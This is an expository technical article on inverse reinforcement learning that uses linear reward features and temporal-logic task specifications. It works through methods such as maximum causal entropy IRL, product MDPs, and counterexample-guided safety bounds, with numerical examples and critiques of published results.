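# Inverse reinforcement learning with task specifications and linear rewards

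## How a reward is inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. The inferred goal is expressed as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects a lot of reward, whereas IRL starts with recorded behaviour (the demonstrations) and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour is good. IRL is useful mainly where people can do a task more easily than they can write down what makes a performance good. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example, because a driver constantly trades off several aims and would struggle to put exact numbers on the trade-offs. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement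 Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early application in which engineers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight and used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

In one branch of IRL, a person gives the learner a task specification in addition to the demonstrations. The specification is high-level information about the task, such as "visit both sites and never enter the red zone", and is often written as a formula in logic. Methods in this branch usually also assume that the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a patch of ground is road or grass. The specification and the linear reward are both meant to address weaknesses of plain IRL.

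### The environment and the inverse problem

Most IRL methods describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a car on a gridded map, the states could be the cells and the actions the four compass directions. The transition probabilities allow for uncertain outcomes. In an example from *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014), a driver who steers left on a slippery road has a small probability of going straight.

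A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Its value from a starting state s₀ is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor:

V^π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Discounting makes earlier rewards count for more, just as people prefer $100 tomorrow to $100 next month. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. An optimal policy has the highest value attainable from every state. Finding a good policy for a given reward is called the forward problem. When the MDP is small and fully known, value iteration solves this problem by repeatedly updating an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, until the estimates converge.

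IRL replaces the reward R in the MDP with a set of demonstrations D, each a sequence of states and actions. The learner must find the reward that best explains them. In the classical version, the learner knows the states, actions and transition probabilities and observes the demonstrations without error, and the expert acts optimally or nearly so. The usual argument for inferring the reward instead of copying the expert's actions is that even a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward still describes what the agent wants. Arora and Doshi take this argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

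### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A basic difficulty in inferring a reward from demonstrations is that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour. With that reward, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Arora and Doshi credit this observation to Ng and Russell (2000), whose *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* also characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal.

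The all-zero reward is only one of many that fit the demonstrations. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and so does adding the same constant to every reward in a task that never ends. Under fixed dynamics, so does potential shaping, which changes the reward using a function of the state. More demonstrations do not remove the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress that the reward stays undetermined even when the learner has perfect information about optimal behaviour. The problem is mathematically ill-posed, so every IRL method needs a principle for choosing among the rewards that fit.

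The same ambiguity makes success hard to measure. Comparing a learned reward with the true one number by number is of little use, because rewards that look different can produce identical behaviour, while a difference in only a few states can change behaviour greatly. Arora and Doshi favour using the true reward to calculate the values of the expert's policy and the learned policy. The difference between these values is the inverse learning error. This measure requires knowing the true reward, so it works only in test problems where the researchers wrote the reward themselves.

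### Linear rewards and feature expectations

A reward with a separate number for every state has a further problem. Vroman points out that where the expert never went, a state-by-state estimate will be inaccurate, since no data bear on it. The common remedy is to describe each state and action by a short list of known numbers, the reward features φ(s, a), and to make the reward a weighted sum of them:

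R(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θₖφₖ(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a)

Learning a linear reward means learning its weights θ. In one of Vroman's test problems, a grid of 16 by 16 cells is divided into 16 square regions, and each feature indicates whether a cell is in a particular region. The learner therefore needs 16 weights instead of 256 separate rewards, one for each cell, and a visit to one cell gives information about the reward of every other cell in its region.

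Linearity also simplifies the arithmetic. Put the weighted sum into the definition of value. The weights are constants, so they come out of the average:

V^π = E[ Σₜ γᵗ θ·φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = θ·E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = θ·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature under that policy. A policy's value is the dot product of the reward weights and its feature expectations. The learner can estimate the expert's feature expectations without knowing the reward, by summing the discounted features along each demonstration and averaging over demonstrations. If the learner then finds a policy with the same feature expectations, that policy has the same value as the expert's whatever the true weights are. This is why feature matching has a performance guarantee.

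A small example shows how much, and how little, one demonstration contributes. A driver can reach her destination by crossing 6 cells of road or 4 cells of grass, and she takes the road. Ignore discounting, and let a road cell cost r and a grass cell cost g. If she chose well, then

6r ≤ 4g, and so g ≥ 1.5r.

The penalty for a grass cell, g, must be at least 1.5 times the penalty for a road cell, r. The demonstration gives only this inequality, so if r = 1, g could be 1.5, 2 or 50. Setting both penalties to zero also satisfies it. A second choice could set an upper bound. If the same driver had elsewhere crossed 2 cells of grass to avoid 4 cells of road, then 2g ≤ 4r, and g would be between 1.5r and 2r. If the map also has gravel but neither route contains any, the gravel count is zero for both routes, so any weight on gravel is consistent with the driver's choice, even a huge reward for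 driving on it.

### Fitting the weights

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and a model in which the expert always takes the best action gives probability zero to a recording with a single slip in it. IRL methods therefore often use a softmax policy (also known as a Boltzmann policy), which makes better actions more likely without making the others impossible:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

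The sum runs over all actions b available in state s. The number β controls how sharply the policy favours good actions. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it approaches the strict optimiser. For the driver's choice between two whole routes, with β = 1 and a penalty of 1 per road cell, the softmax gives the road route a probability of 50% if the penalty per grass cell is 1.5, about 88% if it is 2, and over 99% if it is 3.

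Maximum likelihood IRL looks for the weights that make the demonstrations as probable as possible under the softmax policy. The algorithm in Vroman's thesis starts from random weights and computes Q and the softmax policy by value iteration. It then sums the log probabilities of the demonstrated actions under this policy, calculates how that sum changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights by a small step in the direction that increases it. It repeats these steps with the new weights for a fixed number of rounds.

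Maximizing the likelihood of the demonstrations helps rule out the zero reward. When every reward is zero, the softmax policy chooses at random, and with four actions per cell a particular route of eight moves has a probability of about 1 in 65,000. A reward that makes the expert's route better than its rivals gives that route a much higher probability. Vroman gives an example on a 5-by-5 grid with puddles and a single demonstration, a shortest path to the goal that misses every puddle. An expert indifferent to puddles could have taken this path, but would have been just as likely to take an equally short path through them, so indifference leaves less probability for the observed path. The most likely weights put the goal highest and puddles below plain ground, and give the observed path a probability of 0.1662.

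Maximum causal entropy IRL reaches nearly the same result from a different starting point. It requires the learner's policy to match the expert's feature expectations. Many policies usually do, so the method picks the most random of them. It measures randomness by causal entropy, the average total of −log π(aₜ | sₜ) along a run. "Causal" means that each action may depend only on what came before it, not on the outcomes of later chance events. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same principle to games with very large populations of agents, and justifies choosing the most random policy as "the least biased explanation of the data".

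The reward enters by a side door. To solve the problem of maximising entropy subject to matching features, one attaches a multiplier to each feature, a price on any mismatch. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works through the derivation, and the policy that comes out obeys these equations:

Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

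This is soft value iteration. It has the form of ordinary value iteration with the maximum over actions replaced by a smooth version of it, and θ·φ(s, a) sits exactly where the reward would be. The multipliers can therefore serve as reward weights, a reading that the primer describes as "(somewhat) justified". The full algorithm is short:

1. Start with any weights θ.
2. Solve soft value iteration for the policy π that goes with θ.
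3. Run π forward through the MDP to get its feature expectations μ(π).
4. Change the weights by a small step α in the direction of demonstrated minus expected features: θ ← θ + α( μ(D) − μ(π) ).
5. Repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

If the expert collects more of a feature than the current policy does, its weight goes up. If the expert collects less, it goes down. For a linear reward, the primer proves that this is also the direction that raises the likelihood of the demonstrations under the soft policy. So matching features at maximum entropy and fitting weights by maximum likelihood come to one algorithm here. (The proof treats the demonstrations as a full distribution of behaviour in the same MDP, and for a finite sample it is an approximation.)

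The driver's choice is small enough to work through by hand. When actions have deterministic outcomes and there is no discounting, the probability of a route under this model is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. With all weights starting at zero, each route has probability one half, and the expected features are 3 road cells, 2 grass cells and no gravel. The demonstration has 6, 0 and 0, a difference of +3, −2 and 0, so a step of α = 0.1 gives weights of +0.3 for road, −0.2 for grass and 0 for gravel. This raises the probability of the road route to 93%, and a second step raises it to 95%.

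The weights are a valid solution, but they reward the car for each road cell it crosses, when we would expect a penalty for road and a larger one for grass. A modeller who knows that all driving should be penalised can forbid positive weights, but the demonstration does not contain that information. The weight on gravel is still at its starting value, so gravel ranks between grass and road without any evidence. The updates also never stop, because widening the reward gap between the routes always makes the observed route more probable. Wen, Papusha and Topcu (2017), in *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information*, note that maximum likelihood IRL may need regularisation, a penalty on large weights, to reach a finite answer.

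The "causal" in maximum causal entropy matters when the environment is random. An older method, maximum entropy IRL, scores each whole path by its total reward plus the log probability of the random events along it. In the primer's example, an agent can take a sure path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise lands somewhere worth −100. Maximum entropy IRL subtracts only log 2 from the score of the lucky path, as if the agent could choose the outcome, so it can favour a shortcut that is terrible on average. Maximum causal entropy avoids this mistake by averaging over outcomes that the agent does not control.

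Experiments do not clearly favour one way of fitting linear weights. Vroman compared seven methods on the 16-by-16 grid, with 30% of moves going astray, and found that maximum likelihood IRL was one of the two best when given enough demonstrations. Maximum causal entropy gave its largest weight to the region with the second-highest true reward. This is weak evidence against maximum causal entropy, because she ran it for 100 iterations and the other methods for 1,000, and averaged over only five repetitions. The two methods also solve the forward problem slightly differently. Maximum likelihood IRL averages Q over the softmax policy, while maximum causal entropy uses soft value iteration, which takes a log of a sum. Soft value iteration converges over an infinite horizon whenever γ is below 1, but Vroman left open whether her recursion always does.

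### Stating a task in temporal logic

Weights on features express preferences, such as how much worse grass is than road. Many requirements have a different shape: reach the goal, never touch an obstacle, pick up one thing before another. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for requirements like these. ("Linear" refers here to time, which runs in a single line, and has nothing to do with linear rewards.) Each state of the MDP carries labels, simple statements such as "goal" or "obstacle" that are true or false there. Formulas combine labels with "not", "and" and "or", and with operators about time:

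- "always p" holds if p is true now and at every later step;
- "eventually p" holds if p is true now or at some later step;
- "p until q" holds if q is true at some point and p is true at every step before that.

Strictly, an LTL formula applies to a run that goes on forever, and demonstrations stop. Wen and colleagues therefore restrict themselves to co-safe formulas, those that a finite run can satisfy once and for all. "Eventually goal" is co-safe, since arriving settles it. "Always not obstacle" is not, because however long a clean run has lasted, the next step could spoil it. The way round this is to tie the prohibition to an end point. To express "reach the goal without running into obstacles" they write

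(not obstacle until goal) and (eventually goal).

From a co-safe formula an algorithm can build a task automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels of each state the agent visits and records how far the task has got. For this formula three automaton states are enough:

| Automaton state | Next cell is plain | Next cell is an obstacle | Next cell is the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under way (start) | Under way | Failed | Done |
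| Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

A run through plain, plain, goal ends in "Done". A run through plain, obstacle, goal ends in "Failed", because reaching the goal after an obstacle does not change the state. The automaton reads only the map's labels, so it works for any map with goals and obstacles marked on it.

Wen and colleagues want such formulas for two reasons. Demonstrations cover only part of the environment, so a policy that reproduces them closely may still violate the task's requirements in states the expert never visited. Features also help only as far as the demonstrations involve them. Fitting the driver's demonstrations could not have shown whether gravel is forbidden, but a person who knows that it is can rule out every gravel cell on the map with a one-line formula.

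Plain IRL also omits history, because it assumes a memoryless expert, whose choice depends only on the present state. Suppose a courier must collect a parcel from a depot and then deliver it, and she passes the same junction on both legs, turning left on the way to the depot and right afterwards. If the state is just the cell on the map, the recordings show two opposite actions in one state, and a memoryless policy can do no better than mix them, whatever the reward weights. A task automaton tracks whether she has the parcel, and pairing its state with the map cell gives the junction two separate states, one for each leg.

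## Writing the task down and learning only the preferences

The courier's manager can easily say what the job requires: collect the parcel, deliver it, and stay off the railway line. But she can only guess how many minutes of delay are worth one kilometre of rough track. On one view, a person should therefore write down the requirements, and the algorithm should learn from demonstrations how to trade off terrain, time and comfort. Wen (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning With High-Level Task Specifications*, compares this with learning to drive, where learners study the road rules but pick up driving customs by watching other drivers.

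One argument for writing the task down is that rewards are a poor way to state requirements. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, describe reward design as tedious and error-prone, and offer logical formulas as a more intuitive alternative. Wen points out that someone who designs a reward is usually content if at least one optimal policy does the task, but someone who uses it needs every optimal policy to do so, because an algorithm may return any of them. The all-zero reward is the extreme case, since it makes every policy optimal. For simple tasks, a sparse reward can ensure that every optimal policy does the task, for example by giving 1 for reaching an object within ten steps and 0 otherwise. But a learner then gets so little feedback that it explores very inefficiently.

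Demonstrations are also a poor source of requirements. Wen imagines someone who knows nothing about cars watching videos of a mechanic. The videos show each repair, but not the reason for each step or which steps only this car needed. To work out the conditions for a step, the viewer would generally need to see successful and failed repairs on many different cars. A formula specifies those conditions directly. It can also be used to test the learned policy without knowing the true reward, by checking whether each run satisfies it.

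### Pairing the map with the automaton

Wen, Papusha and Topcu turned this view into an algorithm in *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information*. They start from maximum likelihood IRL with a softmax policy and a linear reward. Their learner receives the demonstrations, a co-safe LTL formula, the state labels, the reward features and the MDP without its reward.

The algorithm first converts the formula into a task automaton and combines it with the environment. The result is a product MDP, in which each state is a pair (s, q) of an environment state s and an automaton state q. Write L(s′) for the labels of state s′, and δ(q, L(s′)) for the automaton's next state after it reads them. The transition probabilities of the product MDP are

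T̄((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = T(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The environment's dynamics are unchanged, and the automaton updates its state at each step. The courier's junction becomes two separate states in the product MDP, so a memoryless policy can take the correct turn on each leg.

The recordings contain only environment states, so the algorithm has to add the automaton states. It pairs the first environment state with the automaton's start state, then uses the labels of each later environment state in turn to find the automaton's next state. Because the automaton is deterministic, each recording translates into exactly one sequence of pairs, of the same length, and removing the automaton states recovers the recording. The demonstrator doesn't need to know about the automaton. However, the translation makes the problem larger. A map of 100 cells and an automaton with six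 states make a product MDP of 600 states, and the algorithm must solve the forward problem on it in every round.

### Scoring a policy against the formula

The product MDP makes it possible to calculate how likely a policy is to satisfy the formula. A run succeeds when it reaches a pair whose automaton state is accepting (the "Done" state in the earlier example). Let y(s̄) be the probability of success from the pair s̄ under policy π. Then

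- y(s̄) = 1 if s̄ is already a success state;
- y(s̄) = 0 if no sequence of moves leads from s̄ to a success state;
- otherwise y(s̄) = Σₐ π(a | s̄) Σ_s̄′ T̄(s̄, a, s̄′) y(s̄′).

In the last line, the chance of success now equals the average chance of success one step later. Since y appears on both sides, the solution is a fixed point, meaning a set of values that the equation leaves unchanged. To find it, the algorithm can set y to 1 in the success states and 0 elsewhere, then apply the equation repeatedly. Suppose that in some state the policy reaches the goal with probability 0.7, hits an obstacle with probability 0.1 and stays put with probability 0.2. The successive values of y in that state are 0, 0.7, 0.84, 0.868 and so on, converging to 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. The rule about hopeless states makes the solution unique. Without it, a failure state that leads only to itself would have the equation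 y = y, which any number solves.

The learner then minimises

J(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a | s̄) − μ g(y).

The first sum runs over the translated demonstrations and is the negative log-likelihood of ordinary maximum likelihood IRL. The function g turns the satisfaction probabilities into one number; in the experiment, it sums them over the starting states. The constant μ sets how much satisfaction matters relative to fitting the demonstrations.

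J sets no minimum level of satisfaction, although the paper describes a guaranteed one. The algorithm trades satisfaction against likelihood, and the user can see the exact probability of satisfaction afterwards. A softmax policy also gives every action some probability, so if a series of wrong moves could end in failure, the probability of success stays below 1.

### Convexity and the gradient

Gradient descent is reliable when a loss is convex, meaning that the loss midway between two settings of the weights is never more than the average of the losses at those settings. *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information* states that the negative log-likelihood is convex in θ. This would be true if Q were linear in θ, as it is for a fixed policy. But Q averages future rewards over the softmax policy, which changes with θ.

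A road with three junctions and no randomness is enough to break the claim. At each of the first two junctions a driver can stop, for a reward of 0, or drive on. At the last she can stop, again for 0, or take a gravel track with a reward of θ. The recording shows her driving on twice and then taking the track. Ignore discounting and let θ = 1. The softmax gives the track a probability of 0.73, so the last junction has a value of 0.73. The probability of driving on is then 0.675 at the second junction and 0.62 at the first, and the negative log-likelihood of the whole recording is 1.18. The same calculation gives 2.08 for θ = 0 and 2.90 for θ = −1. If the loss were convex, the value at 0 could be at most the average of 1.18 and 2.90, which is 2.04. (A discount factor just below 1 gives the same result.)

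This mistake is common. *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also states that the loss is convex for linear rewards, with a softmax over the Q values of the optimal policy. The three junctions are a counterexample to that version too, with losses of 2.70, 2.08 and 0.94. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the loss is convex for soft value iteration, the recursion behind maximum causal entropy, when transitions are deterministic. In that case, the log probability of each step is its reward plus the next state's value minus the present state's value. The intermediate values cancel along a complete demonstration, which leaves a loss that is convex in the reward.

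With random transitions the values no longer cancel, because the policy depends on the average value over possible next states, while the demonstration contains only the state that occurred. The 2026 paper constructs an MDP and a single demonstration for which the loss is not even quasiconvex, so the loss at a point on the straight line between two settings can be higher than at either end. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) had argued for convexity under soft-optimal policies, but the counterexample shows that this cannot hold for every finite set of demonstrations.

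Wen and colleagues also use an approximate gradient, treating the policy as constant when they differentiate Q. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) tested an approximation of this kind and found it much faster than the full derivative and just as accurate on its test problems. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) derives the gradient for soft value iteration, where the derivative of a state's value is exactly the policy-weighted average of the derivatives of Q. Wen and colleagues use the same average, so their gradient would be exact if they used soft values.

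The method is still usable, because with only a handful of weights one can restart the search from several points and keep the best result. But the convexity claim doesn't guarantee that a single run has found the best weights, and the paper doesn't claim that the satisfaction term is convex.

### Three versions on one grid

The experiment in the paper uses a grid of 10 by 10 cells and four moves: up, down, left and right. Most cells are white. Two are green, one is yellow, one is blue and several are red. The agent must visit both green cells in either order and finish at the yellow cell without touching red. All the demonstrations start at the blue cell and do the task correctly, but none of them enters the upper right corner. The formula has the form "initial → (safe and goal)", where

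- initial = not red and not yellow;
- safe = not red until yellow;
- goal = (not yellow until (eventually green₁ and eventually green₂)) and eventually yellow.

Writing down a requirement may be easier than choosing a reward for it, but it is still possible to get the requirement subtly wrong. The "until" in the last line does not strictly require a run to visit the green cells before the yellow one, although it appears to. "Eventually green₁" is already true at the first step of any run that visits that cell later, even if the run visits yellow in between. The formula works here because nothing can leave the yellow cell, so a run that gets there too early can never visit the green cells afterwards. On a map with a way out of the yellow cell, the formula would need to be "(not yellow until green₁) and (not yellow until green₂)".

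The automaton has six states: no green cell visited, only the first, only the second, both, success and failure. The reward has five features:

- f₁ is 1 if the demonstrations contain this state and action, and 0 otherwise;
- f₂ is the probability that the action completes the task;
- f₃ is the probability that the action moves the automaton to "only the second green cell" or "both";
- f₄ is minus the probability that the action leads to a red cell;
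- f₅ is −1 for every step until the task is complete.

(Oddly, f₃ leaves out "only the first green cell", which may be a misprint.) A positive weight on f₄ penalizes red, and a positive weight on f₅ penalizes each step.

Wen and colleagues compared three versions. In Case 1 the learner has no specification and works on the plain map, with f₂ and f₃ replaced by the probabilities of reaching the yellow cell and a green cell. In Case 2 it works on the product MDP but still only maximises likelihood. Case 3 adds the satisfaction term with μ = 0.01. Wen gives the learned weights, together with the probability of satisfying the formula from the worst starting cell and on average over all starting cells:

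| | Case 1: no specification | Case 2: product MDP | Case 3: product MDP and satisfaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁, demonstrated move | 8.5176 | 9.6090 | 10.2010 |
| f₂, final goal | 4.2678 | 2.3128 | 1.8908 |
| f₃, green cells | −0.0442 | 2.7393 | 3.9550 |
| f₄, avoiding red | −0.8208 | −0.0121 | 8.1854 |
| f₅, cost per step | 3.7336 | 2.3221 | 1.8855 |
| Lowest probability | 6.90 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.430 | 0.962 |
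| Average probability | 0.304 | 0.954 | 0.999 |

Without the specification, the learned reward gives a small bonus for entering red cells and almost none for entering green ones. The policy does best in the lower right, where it can join a demonstrated path, and worst in the upper middle, where there are few demonstrations. With the product MDP, the policy improves greatly, though the added memory may not account for all of the improvement, because two of the features also changed. This policy does worst in the upper right corner, which the demonstrations never reached.

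The weight on red changes most, from about zero in Case 2 to 8.2 in Case 3. This is mainly because f₁ marks the moves the demonstrator made. Likelihood depends only on how probable those moves are in the states where she made them, and a large weight on f₁ makes them probable whatever the weight on red is. In Vroman's puddle grid, one path was enough to rank puddles below plain ground, because the low value of puddles helped explain the path. Here f₁ already explains the demonstrated moves, so changing the weight on red (f₄) barely changes the likelihood. The satisfaction term also counts starting cells far from any demonstration, where f₁ is zero and a penalty on red is the most direct way to prevent failures.

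The size of μ shows how flat the likelihood is. With at most 100 starting cells, raising the average satisfaction from 0.954 to 0.999 lowers the objective by no more than about 0.045, while the negative log-likelihood is around 12. This tiny incentive was enough to move the red weight by more than 8. When Wen and colleagues varied μ, running each setting three times, the negative log-likelihood hardly changed, staying between 11.5 and 12.1. So on this grid satisfying the formula cost almost nothing in fit to the demonstrations. (A rerun without the red-cell clause did only slightly worse overall.)

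The experiment is good evidence that a formula can supply information that the demonstrations leave out. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm learns the preferences. Three of the five features describe the task, and f₁ describes the recordings. Only the penalty per step resembles the kind of preference people find hard to state, and the experiment has no true value to compare its learned weight with. The bonus for repeating recorded moves has the largest weight in all three cases, but it would be zero everywhere on a new map with no recordings.

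Case 3 also has an advantage in the comparison because it optimises the probability that the paper uses to judge the result. A planner with the map and the formula could maximise that probability without demonstrations, and would score at least as well. A fuller test would also check whether the learned policy shares the demonstrator's preferences where the formula leaves a choice.

### Keeping the risk below a fixed bound

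A user who needs the risk to stay below 5% cannot set that limit directly with μ, and has to try different values and check each result. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, make the bound part of the specification. They use probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can express statements such as "the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 64 steps is at most 5%". A program called a model checker can calculate whether a given policy in a known MDP satisfies such a statement.

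Zhou and Li's motivating example shows that a learner can acquire an unsafe policy from safe demonstrations. On an 8-by-8 grid where 20% of moves go in a random direction, the expert's own policy has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. Zhou and Li gave the learner 10,000 demonstrations, all successful runs that avoided the unsafe cells. Ordinary apprenticeship learning, the feature-matching method of Abbeel and Ng, produced a policy with an 82.6% chance of entering one. The learned reward was high at the goal but did not distinguish the unsafe cells from other low-reward cells.

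Abbeel and Ng's algorithm keeps a growing set of candidate policies. In each round it looks for the weights under which the expert outscores all the candidates by the widest margin, and adds the optimal policy for those weights to the set. It stops when a candidate's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's. Zhou and Li add counterexamples. When a candidate is too risky, a program finds a small set of unsafe paths that the candidate would follow with a total probability above the bound. These paths have feature expectations too, so the learner can look for weights that favour safe policies over them. The algorithm, which they call counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning (CEGAL), chooses weights ω of length at most 1 to maximise the smallest value of

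k ω·(μ_E − μ_π) + (1 − k) ω·(μ_π′ − μ_cex)

over the safe policies π and π′ found so far and the counterexamples. Here μ_E, μ_π, μ_π′ and μ_cex are the feature expectations of the expert, the two policies and a counterexample. With k = 1 only imitation counts, and a smaller k gives more importance to staying away from the unsafe paths. The algorithm adjusts k as it goes:

1. Start with any policy that satisfies the bound, such as staying in the first cell, and learn a first candidate by ordinary feature matching.
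2. Run the model checker on the candidate.
3. If the candidate is safe and within ε of the expert, return it. If it is safe but further away, add it to the safe set, make the current k the new lower limit, and reset k to 1.
4. If the candidate is unsafe, add its counterexample and move k part of the way towards the lower limit (halfway in the experiments). If k is already almost at the limit, stop and return the safe policy closest to the expert.
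5. Otherwise find new weights, compute the optimal policy for them, and go back to step 2.

Zhou and Li prove that the output always satisfies the bound, and that its feature expectations are at least as close to the expert's as those of the starting policy. The proof is short because the algorithm only returns policies that have passed the check. In the worst case it returns the starting policy, which may do nothing useful. It did much better on the 8-by-8 grid, where the learned policy had a risk of 19.0% with a bound of 20%, and 4.2% with a bound of 5%.

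Two further experiments used standard control problems, each with 2,000 safe demonstrations. In cart-pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for as long as possible, up to 200 steps. A state is unsafe if the pole leans more than 20° while the cart is far out on the same side. In mountain car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley in as few steps as possible, with a limit of 66 steps and speed limits near both edges. The expert needed 40 steps on average.

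| Bound on risk | Cart-pole: risk | Cart-pole: steps upright | Mountain car: risk | Mountain car: steps to the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (feature matching only) | 49.1% | 165 | 69.2% | 54 |
| 60% | – | – | 43.4% | 57 |
| 50% | – | – | 47.2% | 55 |
| 40% | – | – | 29.3% | 61 |
| 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 18.9% | 64 |
| 25% | 9.3% | 136 | – | – |
| 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 4.9% | fails |
| 15% | 6.9% | 118 | – | – |
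| 10% | 7.2% | 136 | – | – |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 | – | – |
| Safest possible policy | 0.0% | 8 | 0.0% | fails |

Every learned policy stays within its bound, and moderate bounds reduce performance only slightly in mountain car and somewhat more in cart-pole. The safest policies are useless, because in cart-pole the pole falls at once and in mountain car the car stays at the bottom of the valley. The algorithm does not always find the best policy a bound allows. In cart-pole, the policy learned under the 10% bound has a lower risk than the one learned under the 30% bound and keeps the pole up for longer, so it would have been the better answer under the 30% bound.

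The guarantee also applies only to the model the checker examines. For the grid, this model is the environment itself. For cart-pole and mountain car, Zhou and Li built an MDP from sampled data instead of using the true dynamics, so the risks in the table are risks in that MDP. Checking also becomes slower as the model grows. One round took about 1.4 seconds on a grid of 64 states and about 57 seconds on one of 4,096.

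Neither method fully separates the written requirement from the learned preferences, because in both the specification influences the learner by changing the reward weights. The weight of 8.2 on red cells reflects the formula and μ, and we can infer very little from it about how much the demonstrator cares about red cells, if she cares at all. It is therefore misleading to read the final weights as her preferences.

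The task and the preferences can be separated more strictly when the reward does not have to come from demonstrations. For a deterministic game against an uncontrolled opponent, Wen first uses the formula to compute a set of strategies that are certain to satisfy it, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning within that set. For pure safety requirements, such as never entering a red cell, the learned strategy satisfies the formula and is optimal for the reward among all strategies that do, so the reward needs no penalty for breaking the rule.

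## Task specifications for a learner that cannot see everything

The methods described so far assume that the learner always knows which state it is in. A robot that takes over the courier's round may not know where it is. The courier knows the whole town, but the robot's camera shows only the nearest walls, so two junctions on opposite sides of town can look the same to it. If she turns left at one and right at the other, the robot cannot tell from what it sees which way to turn.

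This mismatch is called information asymmetry. In *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) separate two of its effects. The learner has only a partial view of the demonstrations, so it may not know where the expert was when she acted. Even if it knew the true reward, it would behave differently from her, because the best policy for an agent unsure of its position can include detours that an expert who knows her position never needs. *PriPG-RL* (2026), which trains robots with the help of a better-informed planner, defines the gap as the set of states that produce the same observation but require different actions. No policy that reacts only to the current observation can reproduce the planner's actions in those states.

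Djeumou and colleagues propose a task specification as a partial remedy. A formula such as "never enter the dead end" still applies when the learner cannot follow the expert's route, and it limits how badly the learner can fail in trying.

### Six cells that look the same

Djeumou and colleagues model the learner's limited sight with a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which adds to the MDP a set of observations and a probability O(z | s) of observing z in state s. A policy can then depend only on the current observation, as in π(a | z), or on that observation and some memory of earlier ones.

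The main test is a maze of 14 cells. Five cells form the top row, and a three-cell corridor leads down from each end and from the middle. The goal is at the bottom of the middle corridor, and the bottom cells of the other two are bad. The agent detects only the walls around it, so the upper two cells of all three corridors look identical. An expert who sees the map goes up in the outer corridors and down in the middle one, but a memoryless learner must use the same rule in all six of these cells.

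A memoryless policy can make the agent safer only by making it take longer to reach the goal. Suppose that in these cells the policy goes up with probability u and down otherwise, and the agent starts in the upper cell of the left corridor. With u = 0.5, it enters the bad cell before getting out a third of the time. With u = 0.9, the risk falls to 1.1%. But because the corridors look the same, the probability that an attempt on the middle corridor reaches the goal also falls from a third to 1.1%, so the agent needs about 91 attempts on average.

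Memory weakens this link, because an agent that remembers passing the middle junction knows which corridor it is in. Djeumou and colleagues give the policy a fixed number of memory states, and the policy updates its memory state after each step. They pair these memory states with the POMDP's states, much as the product MDP pairs MDP states with automaton states. A memoryless policy on the larger model is then a policy with memory on the original one. With ten memory states, the maze model grows from 17 states to 161.

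When the planner is given the true reward, the best memoryless policy found earns 39.24, and the best policy with ten memory states earns 46.32. A planner that tracks the probability of being in each cell (its belief) earns 47.83, and one that sees the whole maze earns 48.22. Memory can therefore recover most of the reward lost to limited sight in this maze.

### Stating the learning problem

The earlier work closest to that of Djeumou and colleagues is Choi and Kim's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (2011), which extended IRL methods from MDPs to POMDPs but used no task specification. Choi and Kim used existing POMDP solvers for the forward problem, and Djeumou and colleagues say such belief-based methods scale to tens of states.

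Djeumou and colleagues keep the linear reward θ·φ(s, a) and maximum causal entropy. A demonstration is a sequence of observations and actions, from which the learner computes a belief b_t(s) for each step. It then estimates the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the states she might have been in:

μ(D) = average over demonstrations of Σₜ γᵗ Σ_s b_t(s) φ(s, aₜ)

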